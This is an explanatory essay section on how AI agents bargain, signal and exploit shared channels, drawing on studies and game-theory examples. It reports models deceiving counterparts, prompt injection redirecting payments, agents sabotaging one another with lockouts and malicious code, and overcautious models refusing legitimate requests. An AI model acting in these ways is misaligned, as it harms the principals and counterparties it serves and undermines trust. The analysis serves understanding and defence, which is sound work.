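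To see how checking changes behaviour, the researchers ran Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver under two other sets of rules. With no checks available and no penalty for making claims, Grok lied much more, both about facts that had been checkable (fabrication) and about facts that never were (exaggeration). When GPT-5 mini automatically saw the truth about anything Grok mentioned, Grok almost stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead. GPT-5 mini's estimates were most accurate when it saw the truth automatically and least accurate when it had no checks.

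This result is roughly what the theory predicts, but it comes from a single pair of models. The version without checks also made claims free, which may explain part of the increase in lying. For a designer, this probably means that making a fact checkable is not enough. The receiver also needs a list of the facts it should expect, so that it notices when any are missing.

Mahmud and colleagues also improved one receiver, Grok, without retraining it. They took the best receiver from each round of the tournament, calculated how often these receivers checked each kind of claim and how much they spent, and put those figures in Grok's prompt with a spending limit. Grok's average payoff rose by 6.5% in the large version, where its spending on checks fell by 18.7%, but by only 0.8% in the small version. Grok gained mainly by spending less on checks, while its judgement stayed about the same. The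 senders' messages were replayed from the original tournament, so the senders could not adapt to the new pattern of checks.

### Reputation and repeated dealing

When B can't check a claim now, it may find out later whether the claim was true, which can give A a reason to be honest if A cares about future work. Suppose A earns 10 from each honest job and 40 from a job on which it cheats, and after every job there is a 90% chance of another. If A stays honest, its expected earnings are 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ..., or 100 in total. If B never rehires an agent that cheated, cheating on the first job earns A only 40, so A does better by staying honest. Reputation extends this incentive to A's dealings with people it hasn't met, if B tells them what happened.

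Reputation may also make agents more willing to admit bad news. Smith points out that company managers publish unfavorable forecasts more often than the standard disclosure models can explain, and suggests that some of them want to be known as forthcoming.

This works only when the listener eventually learns whether the claim was true. B will learn whether the program needed half the cluster, but in bargaining it may never learn whether A could have gone lower than 900.

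It also works only if A can't easily escape its record. Suppose A can cheat, return under a new name and be treated like any other newcomer. Cheating is worth 40 plus a 90% chance of a fresh start worth 100, or 130 in total, so A cheats. B can make honesty the better choice again by requiring every newcomer to do four unpaid jobs. A fresh start is then worth about 66, and cheating about 99, just less than the 100 from staying honest. But honest newcomers have to do the unpaid jobs too, and B may turn away good agents because it can't tell them from returning cheats.

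People can change their names as well, but an AI agent may need only a new cryptographic key. Copying makes the problem worse, because an operator can send a fresh copy to cheat and keep the original agent's record clean. A hundred copies can also write one another glowing reviews. The operator can even build up a good record with a careful model and then put a cheaper one behind the same key. B would see a valid signature from an agent with an excellent history and have no way to tell that the model had changed.

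If B can get a copy of A, it can test the copy thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human seller. The results are useful if the agent B later deals with has the same weights and instructions as the copy, and doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. In practice the instructions are usually private, so it is safer to attach a record of past behaviour to the principal, such as a registered company, which can't change its identity as easily as its agents can.

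### Costly signals

A can also try to show its quality by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a worse agent. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, education can convince an employer that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to complete.

Suppose B pays 100 to an agent it thinks is reliable and 40 to one it thinks is unreliable. A difficult test costs a reliable agent 20 to pass and an unreliable one 80. A reliable agent takes the test and nets 80, while an unreliable one skips it and accepts 40, because passing would net it only 20. B can then tell which agents are reliable without checking their work. If the test cost both 20, both would take it, and B couldn't tell them apart.

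Many signals that work for people have this problem when agents send them. A long, tailored proposal used to suggest that the writer was serious, but a language model can produce one with almost no effort, whether or not the agent is any good. Copies of an agent can also share the cost of a signal. If an unreliable agent pays 80 to pass the test once and ten copies then use the certificate, the cost is only 8 per copy, and the certificate is worth an extra 60 to each. An operator can also keep entering agents under new names until one gets lucky, then show B only that result.

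A deposit that A loses if its claim proves false is more reliable, because ten copies making ten promises need ten deposits, and A can't recover the money by taking a new name. A deposit also costs a liar more than an honest agent, as a good signal should. But someone has to establish later that the claim was false, so a deposit can't support a claim that nobody can ever check.

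## What changes when AI agents bargain over a contested outcome?

Bargaining often depends on claims that nobody can ever check. Suppose agent A is again selling agent B a block of computing time. A would accept 700 or more, and B would pay up to 1,000. Any price between these two reservation values leaves both better off than no deal, so this is the range of possible agreement. The 300 between the limits is the surplus, the deal's total value to the two of them. A price of 900 gives A 200 of the surplus and B 100, while a price of 750 gives A 50 and B 250. Even someone who knew both limits couldn't calculate the correct price, because every price in the range produces the same total surplus.

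If B would pay no more than 600, there is no such range and the right outcome is no deal. At the start, neither agent knows whether the range exists.

### What the two sides can check

B can check quite a lot. It can run a speed test on A's machines before buying, and it can ask for a mandate, signed by A's principal, showing that A may sell on these terms. Both agents can sign the same final text, and B can later compare the hours it received with the hours it paid for.

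Reservation values, patience and intentions are much harder to check. A's electricity bill would show part of its costs, but not what another customer might pay. Showing B the instructions A gave its agent would not prove A's limit either. Principals often write the limit into these instructions, but a principal who would take 700 can tell its agent that the limit is 900. The agent would then believe its own claim that it cannot go lower than 900, so even a perfect lie detector would only reveal what the principal had told it.

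A's own principal knows the real limit, so it can check a deal before signing. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models bargain over supply contracts and told them to reject any deal that lost them money. In negotiations between the weakest models from each of three companies, one side accepted such a deal 19.2% of the time, while the strongest models never did. A short program that calculates expected profit could have blocked these contracts without any information about the other side.

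### Why some worthwhile deals fail

The designer of a marketplace might want every worthwhile deal to go through. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is generally impossible when one buyer and one seller bargain over one item. Their theorem assumes that each side knows its own limit but only the probabilities for the other's. The two limits are independent, and each can fall anywhere in its own range. These ranges overlap, so a deal is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both sides care only about their expected profit. Under these conditions, no mechanism has an equilibrium with all of these properties:

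- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to add money.

The theorem covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including ones that let the agents exchange as many messages as they like.

One rule that makes honesty the best policy is to have both agents report their limits and, if there is a deal, have B pay A's reported limit while A receives B's. A's report then affects whether a deal happens but not how much A gets, so A has no reason to exaggerate, and the same is true for B. But if A's limit is 700 and B's is 1,000, B pays 700 and A receives 1,000, so someone else has to supply the other 300. Other rules that make honesty the best policy divide the money differently, but any such rule that closes every worthwhile deal must give the two sides more, on average,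 than the deals are worth.

The problem arises only under certain conditions. If everyone knows that A would accept 750 and that B would pay it, a fixed price of 750 always works. The problem also shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough. That may apply to some people, but not to an agent instructed to maximise expected profit.

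Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple example in 1983, the double auction. The buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,200. In the best-known equilibrium, each side's price depends on its limit in a straight line:

- The buyer bids two-thirds of its limit plus 100.
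- The seller asks two-thirds of its limit plus 300.

A buyer with a limit of 750 therefore bids 600. The seller's asks are spread evenly from 300 to 1,100, so raising the bid by 1 gives the buyer a 1 in 800 chance of an extra deal worth 150. But there is already a 300 in 800 chance of a deal, and in each of those cases the higher bid raises the price by 0.5. The expected gain and the expected cost are both 150/800, so the buyer gains nothing by bidding more.

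If the seller's limit is 300, it asks 500, and this buyer pays 550. A buyer with a limit of 450 bids only 400, so there is no deal, even though any price between 300 and 450 would have helped both. In general, the two trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 300 above the seller's, which is a quarter of the range of possible limits.

About 44% of worthwhile deals fail in this equilibrium, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so only about 16% of the possible surplus is lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule would do better on average in this case. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, found that the double auction can have many equilibria, and that for most other beliefs about the limits, these equilibria fall short of the best a rule could achieve. More intelligent agents would not avoid the loss, because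 it comes from each side's incentive to misstate its limit.

### Talk before the offers

Cheap talk about limits can sometimes be credible, even though a seller always wants a higher price and a buyer a lower one. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed this in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, using a model in which a buyer and a seller talk before they submit prices in a double auction. Their talk can be credible because it also affects whether serious bargaining takes place at all.

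In a simpler example, both agents know that A's limit is 700, but only B knows whether its own limit is 1,000 or 760. They usually split the surplus evenly, based on what B has said about its limit. The time A spends negotiating is worth between 0 and 60 to it, with every value equally likely.

- If B says it is keen, A expects to earn 150. It always negotiates, and the price is 850.
- If B says it is only mildly interested, A expects to earn 30. It negotiates only half the time, and the price is 730.

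If B's limit is 1,000, it earns 150 by saying it is keen. If it pretended to be only mildly interested, it would earn 270 half the time, or 135 on average. If B's limit is 760, it can't pay 850, so it does better to admit its mild interest. B tells the truth in both cases, even though A can't check what it says, because a buyer with more to gain from a deal loses more if the seller walks away.

*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) found signs of the same trade-off in millions of online negotiations between people. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12% lower but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. Some sellers seem to use a round number to show that they would take less for a quick sale.

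### Binding offers and free words

AI researchers compared offers with cheap talk before language models could haggle in English. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of small neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items. In some versions the agents could send each other proposals, which were binding if the other side accepted. In others they could send strings of symbols that had no fixed meaning and committed them to nothing. Selfish agents earned points only for their own items, while "prosocial" agents were rewarded for the combined total. These are the average shares of the highest possible combined reward:

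| What the agents could send | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 87% | 93% |
| Symbols only | 75% | 99% |
| Both | 87% | 92% |
| Nothing | 77% | 95% |

Selfish agents did no better with non-binding symbols than with no communication, and their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. Binding proposals did help. An agent could ask for too much, but it was held to its proposal if the other agent accepted. Cao and colleagues suspect that symbols would have worked better if the agents had met repeatedly and could have punished lies.

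These agents also had to invent a language from nothing, so they may have failed to create one rather than failed to use one. Language models start out with a shared language, and Liang and Xu tested how much it helps them. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu ran 2,160 negotiations in which the agents could send messages alongside their offers, and another 2,160 with offers only:

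| | Messages and offers | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of the possible surplus | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |

Free conversation helped only a little. One likely reason is that the offers already conveyed much of what mattered. When buyers moved first, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, so a seller could often tell which kind it faced. The failure rate was low partly because the theorem's conditions didn't hold. Both sides knew that the product cost 30 and sold for 60, so a profitable deal was always possible.

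Removing the messages had more effect on who got the surplus, at least for some models. When GPT-5-mini bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% without messages. For two of Google's models, the surplus shifted towards sellers, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change. A principal therefore can't assume that closing the chat will favour its own side.

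Words may matter more when the negotiation is less structured. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. They found that principles from research on human negotiation still applied. Liang and Xu describe a warm style as an important influence on the outcomes, but the agents had different prompts, so the warmer ones may also have used other good tactics.

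Another difficulty is that a deal may be worth little if nothing enforces it. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game of conquest in which four players make private, non-binding deals. A mixed group of language models sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations, judging by their private reasoning, and kept 70.2% of their agreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best players, deceived more often (31.2% of negotiations) but also kept more of its agreements (77.7%). Human players kept 65.4%. An agent's record of keeping promises is therefore a poor guide to whether it is being honest about its plans.

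Agents in that game still benefited from negotiating. An agent that could not negotiate won 12.3% of its games, compared with 22.2% for one that could. Prompting an agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%, but prompting it to bargain harder raised the rate almost as much, to 30.9%.

### Do stronger models take more from weaker ones?

Often they do. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations at Yale. Five models played every role against one another and against copies of themselves, over 600 listings for ordinary goods. An agent made binding offers with one tool and sent messages with another, so a program could always tell a real offer from a remark. For 200 of the listings there was no range of possible agreement, though the agents didn't know which ones.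 These are the average shares of the surplus when a deal was possible and the two sides reached one:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price, and o3 used it most fully. It opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller, so its opening price revealed little about what it would accept.

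Although o3 bargained hard, it still closed 98.0% of the worthwhile deals as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share, yet it closed the fewest deals, 86.4%. Hard bargaining may lose more deals in other settings. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), purpose-built statistical agents used aggressive proposals to earn more than people or language models, but the other players frequently rejected those proposals.

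A strong opponent can also push a weak agent past its own limit. When no price was acceptable to both sides and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold for less than its minimum in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. o3 never did this against a copy of itself. These models are now old, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests that newer ones rarely accept such deals. Without these violations, a gap in skill is harder to notice, because a poor deal within both sides' limits doesn't break any rule that a program could check.

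People may not notice the gap either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings, with no human involvement once trading began. In two of the four parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

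Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This is understandable, since a person who sees only the final price can't tell what price a better agent would have got. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

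The stronger model took more of the surplus within OpenAI's family, but this doesn't always happen between companies. GPT-5.2 took 65% when it sold to GPT-5-mini and 52% when it bought from it. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model in Liang and Xu's study, kept only 27.3% when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91.4%. Its results against other companies' models suggest that the buyer got so much because the seller was very bad at selling, rather than because of its own skill.

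Patience also affected the split. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side's profit would shrink with every extra round. In theory, a buyer that loses 60% of its profit each round should get about 13% of the surplus when bargaining with a seller that loses 10%. Buyers played by the models got 40%. When the rates were swapped, they got 71% instead of 91%, so both splits were closer to even than the theory predicts. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation explained by the study's main design, but that design explained only about 15% of the total variation.

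The agents in this study knew each other's patience, but in practice they would have to rely on each other's claims about it. A principal can also prompt its agent to be more or less patient than the principal is. Exaggerating patience didn't always help. When the buyer was patient, five of the nine models did better on average if their prompts made them less patient than the buyer.

### Turning the contest into a test

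If the agents can't check each other's limits, they could try basing the price on something they can check. Suppose A and B agree to use "the market price" for computing time. Last month's average was 820, the largest provider lists it at 940, and A's costs plus 10% come to 760. Both agents can verify all three figures, but all three lie between 700 and 1,000, so A will argue for 940 and B for 760, leaving them 180 apart even though they agreed on the principle. Similarly, both sides in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament could look up an item's past high and low prices, and some agents still got far more of the surplus than others.

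This also happened when agents weren't negotiating a price, in an Anthropic experiment where three copies of a model were rewriting the same program in different languages. Every model tested assumed at first that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

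Across 120 runs for each model, most conflicts with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, meaning every agent agreed to the outcome. In many successful runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their malicious programs and asked a human to step in. In some runs with the Mythos models, though, one agent had already won by force before it reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce.

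In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance tournament instead. The Rust agent that worried about seeming to pick a favourable metric had also noted in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win, and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". Both parts of that description seem fair. Speed is sensible to measure, and the measurement would have been the same whoever proposed it. But Rust programs usually run fast, so choosing speed largely decided the winner.

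Suppose the three programs had these invented results:

| Test | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | 90,000 | 60,000 | 25,000 |
| Seconds to build the program | 95 | 6 | 20 |
| Members of the team who know the language | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Anyone can verify every number in the table. Rust wins the first test, Go the second and TypeScript the third. An agent that can predict these results will bargain over the test just as it would have bargained over the language. If the agents combine the tests into one score, they will argue over how much weight each test should get. Drawing a test at random would give each language a one in three chance of winning, but the agents could get the same odds by drawing lots for the language, without measuring anything.

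A test still has advantages over open conflict, because it gives the agents a definite point at which to stop and lets the loser confirm that the winner didn't cheat. It is fairest when the agents agree on it before any of them can predict the result, but that is difficult for copies of one model that all know how fast Rust tends to be.

Agreeing on a test also doesn't give the agents authority to commit to its result. The users who lost the tournament might have cared more about who would maintain the code than about its speed. The agents could have found this out by asking them, as agents in many of the other truces did.

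## How can one party exploit a shared channel?

Suppose agent A would sell a block of computing time for 60 or more, and agent B would pay up to 100. A price of 80 splits the surplus of 40 evenly. To get more than its half, A can use the channel to work on B's beliefs, secrets, instructions, options or attention:

| What A exploits | What A might do | What helps B |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claim that its costs are 90 | A second source that A doesn't control |
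| Secrets | Find out that B would pay 100 | A principal that doesn't tell B its real limit |
| Instructions | Send text that B's model follows as an order | Limits on what B can do without approval |
| Options | Say that the offer expires in a minute | Time to collect other offers |
| Attention | Send so many messages that B misses a rival's offer | A cap on messages from each principal |

One message can do several of these things. If A falsely tells B that another buyer will pay 95 but only until noon, A misleads B about demand and rushes B's decision.

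### False reports

A second source helps only if B uses it well. In the experiment where one of four scouts lied to a listener, Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One trusted everybody and averaged their reports. The other ignored the liar once two other scouts contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting everybody and knowing exactly whom to believe, and this ordering held in four scenarios. All the models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but they tended not to act on this unless prompted.

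Ignoring contradicted scouts works when most scouts are honest. If one operator ran three of the four, two of them could contradict the honest scout and get it ignored. B should therefore count independent principals rather than agents, which is difficult if an operator can create copies under new names.

Agents can also lie about what they are going to do. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four language models play a game in which each player broadcasts one word and then hunts either stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise the stag hunters get nothing. A player who hunts hare always gets 3. In some trials the researchers replaced one player with a program that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare.

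Under the rules, a group with such a player can never catch the stag, so its success rate was 0%. The other players chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, after they had seen the betrayal. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, and players who did so averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama usually didn't, and players who didn't switch for good averaged 0.45. After four betrayals, one Qwen player reasoned that the repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust.

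The deceiver gained nothing by lying. It got 3 points a round, but would have got 10 in any round where everyone kept their word. A player that broke its word only half the time earned 2.64, more than the others' 2.37 but still less than 3. This kind of deception would therefore mainly suit a rival that wanted to sabotage the group.

El Mir and colleagues also varied who could hear whom. When everyone heard everyone, the honest players chose stag 50% of the time and earned 1.5 points a round. In another arrangement, a hub player heard everyone and the other three heard only the hub. The honest players then chose stag 28% of the time and earned 2.2 points a round if the hub was honest, and chose it 13% of the time and earned 2.6 points if the hub was the deceiver. Hunting stag was hopeless in all three cases, so the players did better when they gave up on it more often, although El Mir and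 colleagues describe the drop in stag hunting as extra damage.

Limiting who could hear whom also mattered when there was no deceiver, but mainly when the players knew about it. In a ring where each player heard only its two neighbours, the group caught the stag in 5% of rounds if the prompts explained the restriction and in 100% if they didn't. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from worrying about hidden messages, not from missing them. That may be right, but the prompts that explained the restriction also asked whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other prompts left out the number of players. Even when no messages were hidden, the two sets of prompts gave success rates of 70% and 100%, so the wording alone made a difference.

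A lie can also lose the liar a deal. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to sell an item that cost it 22.4 to GPT-5.1, which valued the item at 26.6. Sonnet noted in its private reasoning that an offer of 25 would be profitable, but told GPT-5.1 that 25 was below its cost. GPT-5.1 inferred that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and made a final offer of 26. Sonnet rejected this too, so both got nothing.

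B can refute some false claims by calculation. In another of these negotiations, GPT-5.1 said that no trade could benefit both sides, but Gemini challenged this and secured the best trade available. However, checking claims doesn't reveal what A has left out, and senders in the MixTalk game switched to leaving out information when their lies were sure to be detected.

### Leaked secrets

If A learns that B would pay up to 100, A can ask for 99. B gains 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it should accept if it cannot make a counter-offer. Raising the price from 80 to 99 increases A's gain from 20 to 39 and cuts B's from 20 to 1, while their combined gain stays at 40.

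The secret is less useful if A can't make the offer. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models on bargaining over a single item. In the shortest version, one agent named a price and the other could only accept or reject it. When the seller named the price, all ten models gained more on average as sellers if only the seller knew both sides' limits than if both sides knew only whether a deal was possible. When the buyer named the price, giving the seller the same information left its gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten.

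Agents leak secrets even when nobody is trying to extract them. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, gave groups of three to seven agents 200 negotiation tasks, such as agreeing on a renewable energy project. Each agent had private facts, and a separate model read the conversation and judged which of them an observer could infer. These are the shares of private information that leaked:

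| Model | Not told what was secret | Told to keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Most of these leaks were hints. When told to keep its secrets, GPT-5 fully revealed 5% of them and hinted at another 20%. Juneja and colleagues chose private facts that mattered to the task, so some hints may have been hard to avoid. For instance, an agent that argues for a quick deal reveals that it is in a hurry.

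Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested agents against a counterparty that probes for secrets and applies pressure. In one task, the agent had to sell a used car without revealing the owner's minimum price. Nine of the 13 models handled these conversations fairly well, but even those nine leaked something in 12% of conversations, and in 18% on a fresh set of tasks. Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells agents of this kind.

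B can also reveal its limit through its offers. If a buyer offers 2,600, then 2,850, then 2,950, a seller can guess that its limit is about 3,000. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations and trained standard prediction programs to guess the limit from the offers. The programs came close in 82 to 83% of cases. Adding random variation to the offers reduced this to between 33 and 40%, but fewer negotiations ended in a deal (90.4%, down from 97.0%). Real negotiators' limits may be harder to guess, because Rani's simulated buyer followed a fixed formula that reached its exact limit in the last round.

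Telling an agent to keep a secret helps only a little, so it is safer not to give it the secret. B's principal could give B a limit of 85 and have it ask before going higher. B then can't reveal the 100, because it was never told that number. But A could still discover the 85 if B accepts any price within its limit. A would start at 150 and come down by 1 at a time until B said yes. To prevent this, B has to turn down some prices it could accept, which means losing some deals.

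Making everyone's limits public doesn't solve the problem either. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed prices. When the agents knew one another's exact limits, rather than only how those limits ranked, sellers asked for more, most buyers offered less, and many worthwhile trades failed. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only the rankings and 64.1% when they knew the exact limits.

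### Messages that act as instructions

A language model reads its principal's instructions and A's messages as one sequence of text. Labels mark where each part came from, and the model has learned to respect them, but nothing forces it to. An ordinary payment program can store A's message as data without running it as a command. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, says that language models inherently don't distinguish between instructions and data, and that the usual defences try to impose this distinction afterwards.

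B can't ignore every request in a message, because responding to requests may be its job. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same message can be data in one context and an instruction in another. If B's principal asks for a summary of the inbox, an email that asks for project details is something to report. If the principal asks B to deal with the inbox, B may think it should send the details. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), models also judge who wrote a text by cues such as its style and position. A model can therefore treat a message that resembles the principal's writing as if the principal had written it.

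Prompt injection means using outside text to make a model do something its user didn't ask for. A can gain far more this way than by making a false claim about costs. If B can spend 10,000 of its principal's money, prompt injection could gain A up to 10,000, while a false claim about costs could gain it at most the surplus of 40.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested manipulation in simulated markets. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, and placed and paid for orders. The researchers gave some businesses descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or instructions aimed at the customer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the strongest instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant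 market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the injected instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also influenced the small models.

These models are now old, but newer ones probably haven't eliminated the risk. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. A filter that checks only for obvious commands would miss many of these attacks.

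The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. The practical response is to give it less authority. B could negotiate freely while a separate program handled the money, paying only the agreed seller and never more than 100. A might still talk B into paying the full 100, but it couldn't empty the account.

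### Threats, deadlines and first moves

Suppose A says it will walk away unless B pays 95. If B believes this, it should accept, because a gain of 5 is better than nothing. But if B offers 80 and A walks away, A gives up a gain of 20. B therefore has good reason to doubt the threat unless A has another buyer or can't easily back down.

A's principal could make the threat credible by using an agent that rejects anything below 95 and proving to B that nobody can change the agent. B would then do best to pay 95, so A would gain by giving up its freedom to compromise. But if B's principal has already committed to paying no more than 65, there is no deal and the two sides lose the whole 40. A commitment works only if the other side learns of it before making its own. B's principal could discourage such commitments by announcing in advance that B won't deal with agents that can't negotiate.

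Making the last possible offer has a similar effect. When Erdogan and colleagues told buyers and sellers each other's limits and allowed only one offer, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if the buyer did. Allowing six messages narrowed the gap for GPT-5.1 sellers, who got 74.5% when they went first and 32.6% when they went second, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% and 17.4%.

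Agents also used the deadline. In the six-message version, only the first five messages could contain an offer. GPT-5.1 agents that knew both limits still made an offer in the fifth message in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those they demanded more than in their previous offer.

A can make any offer look like its last by claiming a false deadline. Li and Shi count giving in to this pressure as a separate failure from leaking, because an agent can keep its limit secret and still give in. In their example, a buyer offers 11,500 for the used car and says that it has two other cars to see that afternoon. The seller's agent agrees, although the owner's minimum is 12,000.

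In Microsoft's simulated markets, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time, even without a deadline. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. This habit does no harm if all the proposals are equally good, but a business that knows about it can reply instantly and charge more. As a simple defence, a program can hold all proposals until a fixed time and then show them to the agent together. If a seller says that its price won't last that long, the agent can ask its principal before accepting.

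### Flooding

A can exploit a shared channel without convincing B of anything, because a message can take almost no effort to send and still take time to read. Suppose B can check ten bug reports a day and normally receives ten genuine ones. If A adds 990 plausible false reports a day and B picks which ones to check at random, B will find only one genuine report every ten days on average.

Agents can flood a shared channel without hostile intent. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

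Agents can also do worse when they have too many choices. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. The extra results were ordinary businesses, but a dishonest business could probably produce a similar effect by listing itself under many names.

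A limit on messages should therefore apply to each principal, since a limit on each agent would encourage A to make copies. Another option is to charge a deposit of 1 per report and return it if the report is genuine. Flooding the channel would then cost A up to 990 a day, while honest senders would get their money back. But someone would still have to check each report before returning its deposit.

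### The cost of suspicion

B could avoid most of these problems by ignoring everything A writes, but then it would lose a deal worth 20. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more suspicious would help them against the lying scout but hurt them in the hidden-profile test, where the lone dissenter is right.

Li and Shi's results show how expensive suspicion can be. They also tested whether agents would carry out legitimate requests, such as summarising the principal's own notes. Three of the 13 models were far more cautious than the nine that did fairly well, and one fell in between:

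| | Leaked a secret | Failed to carry out a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Nine more balanced models | 12% | 14% |
| Three very cautious models | 3% | 67% |

Li and Shi tried special prompts and several kinds of training, but none produced a model that did very well on both measures. They argue that the trade-off is structural. Their failed attempts make this plausible, but another method might still work. Part of the problem seems to be that agents confuse their principal with the other side. In 12 conversations designed to test this, labelling whom the agent was talking to reduced wrongful refusals from 9 to 3 without making leaks more likely.

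Li and Shi also cite a similar trade-off in Anthropic's models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, then found that this training contributed to dishonesty. It left the training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

B can be less suspicious of a message when wrongly trusting it would cost little. Suppose A writes that a slower machine would do the same job. Testing this costs B 1 and would save it 10 if A is right, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that A is right is more than 1 in 10. Now suppose A writes that its bank details have changed. If this is true, paying the new account promptly saves B a late fee of 1, but if it is false, B loses 100, so B should be more than 99% sure before it pays. B can therefore reasonably act on the first message but not the second, even though both came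 from A.

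## When does unverifiable talk help agents cooperate?

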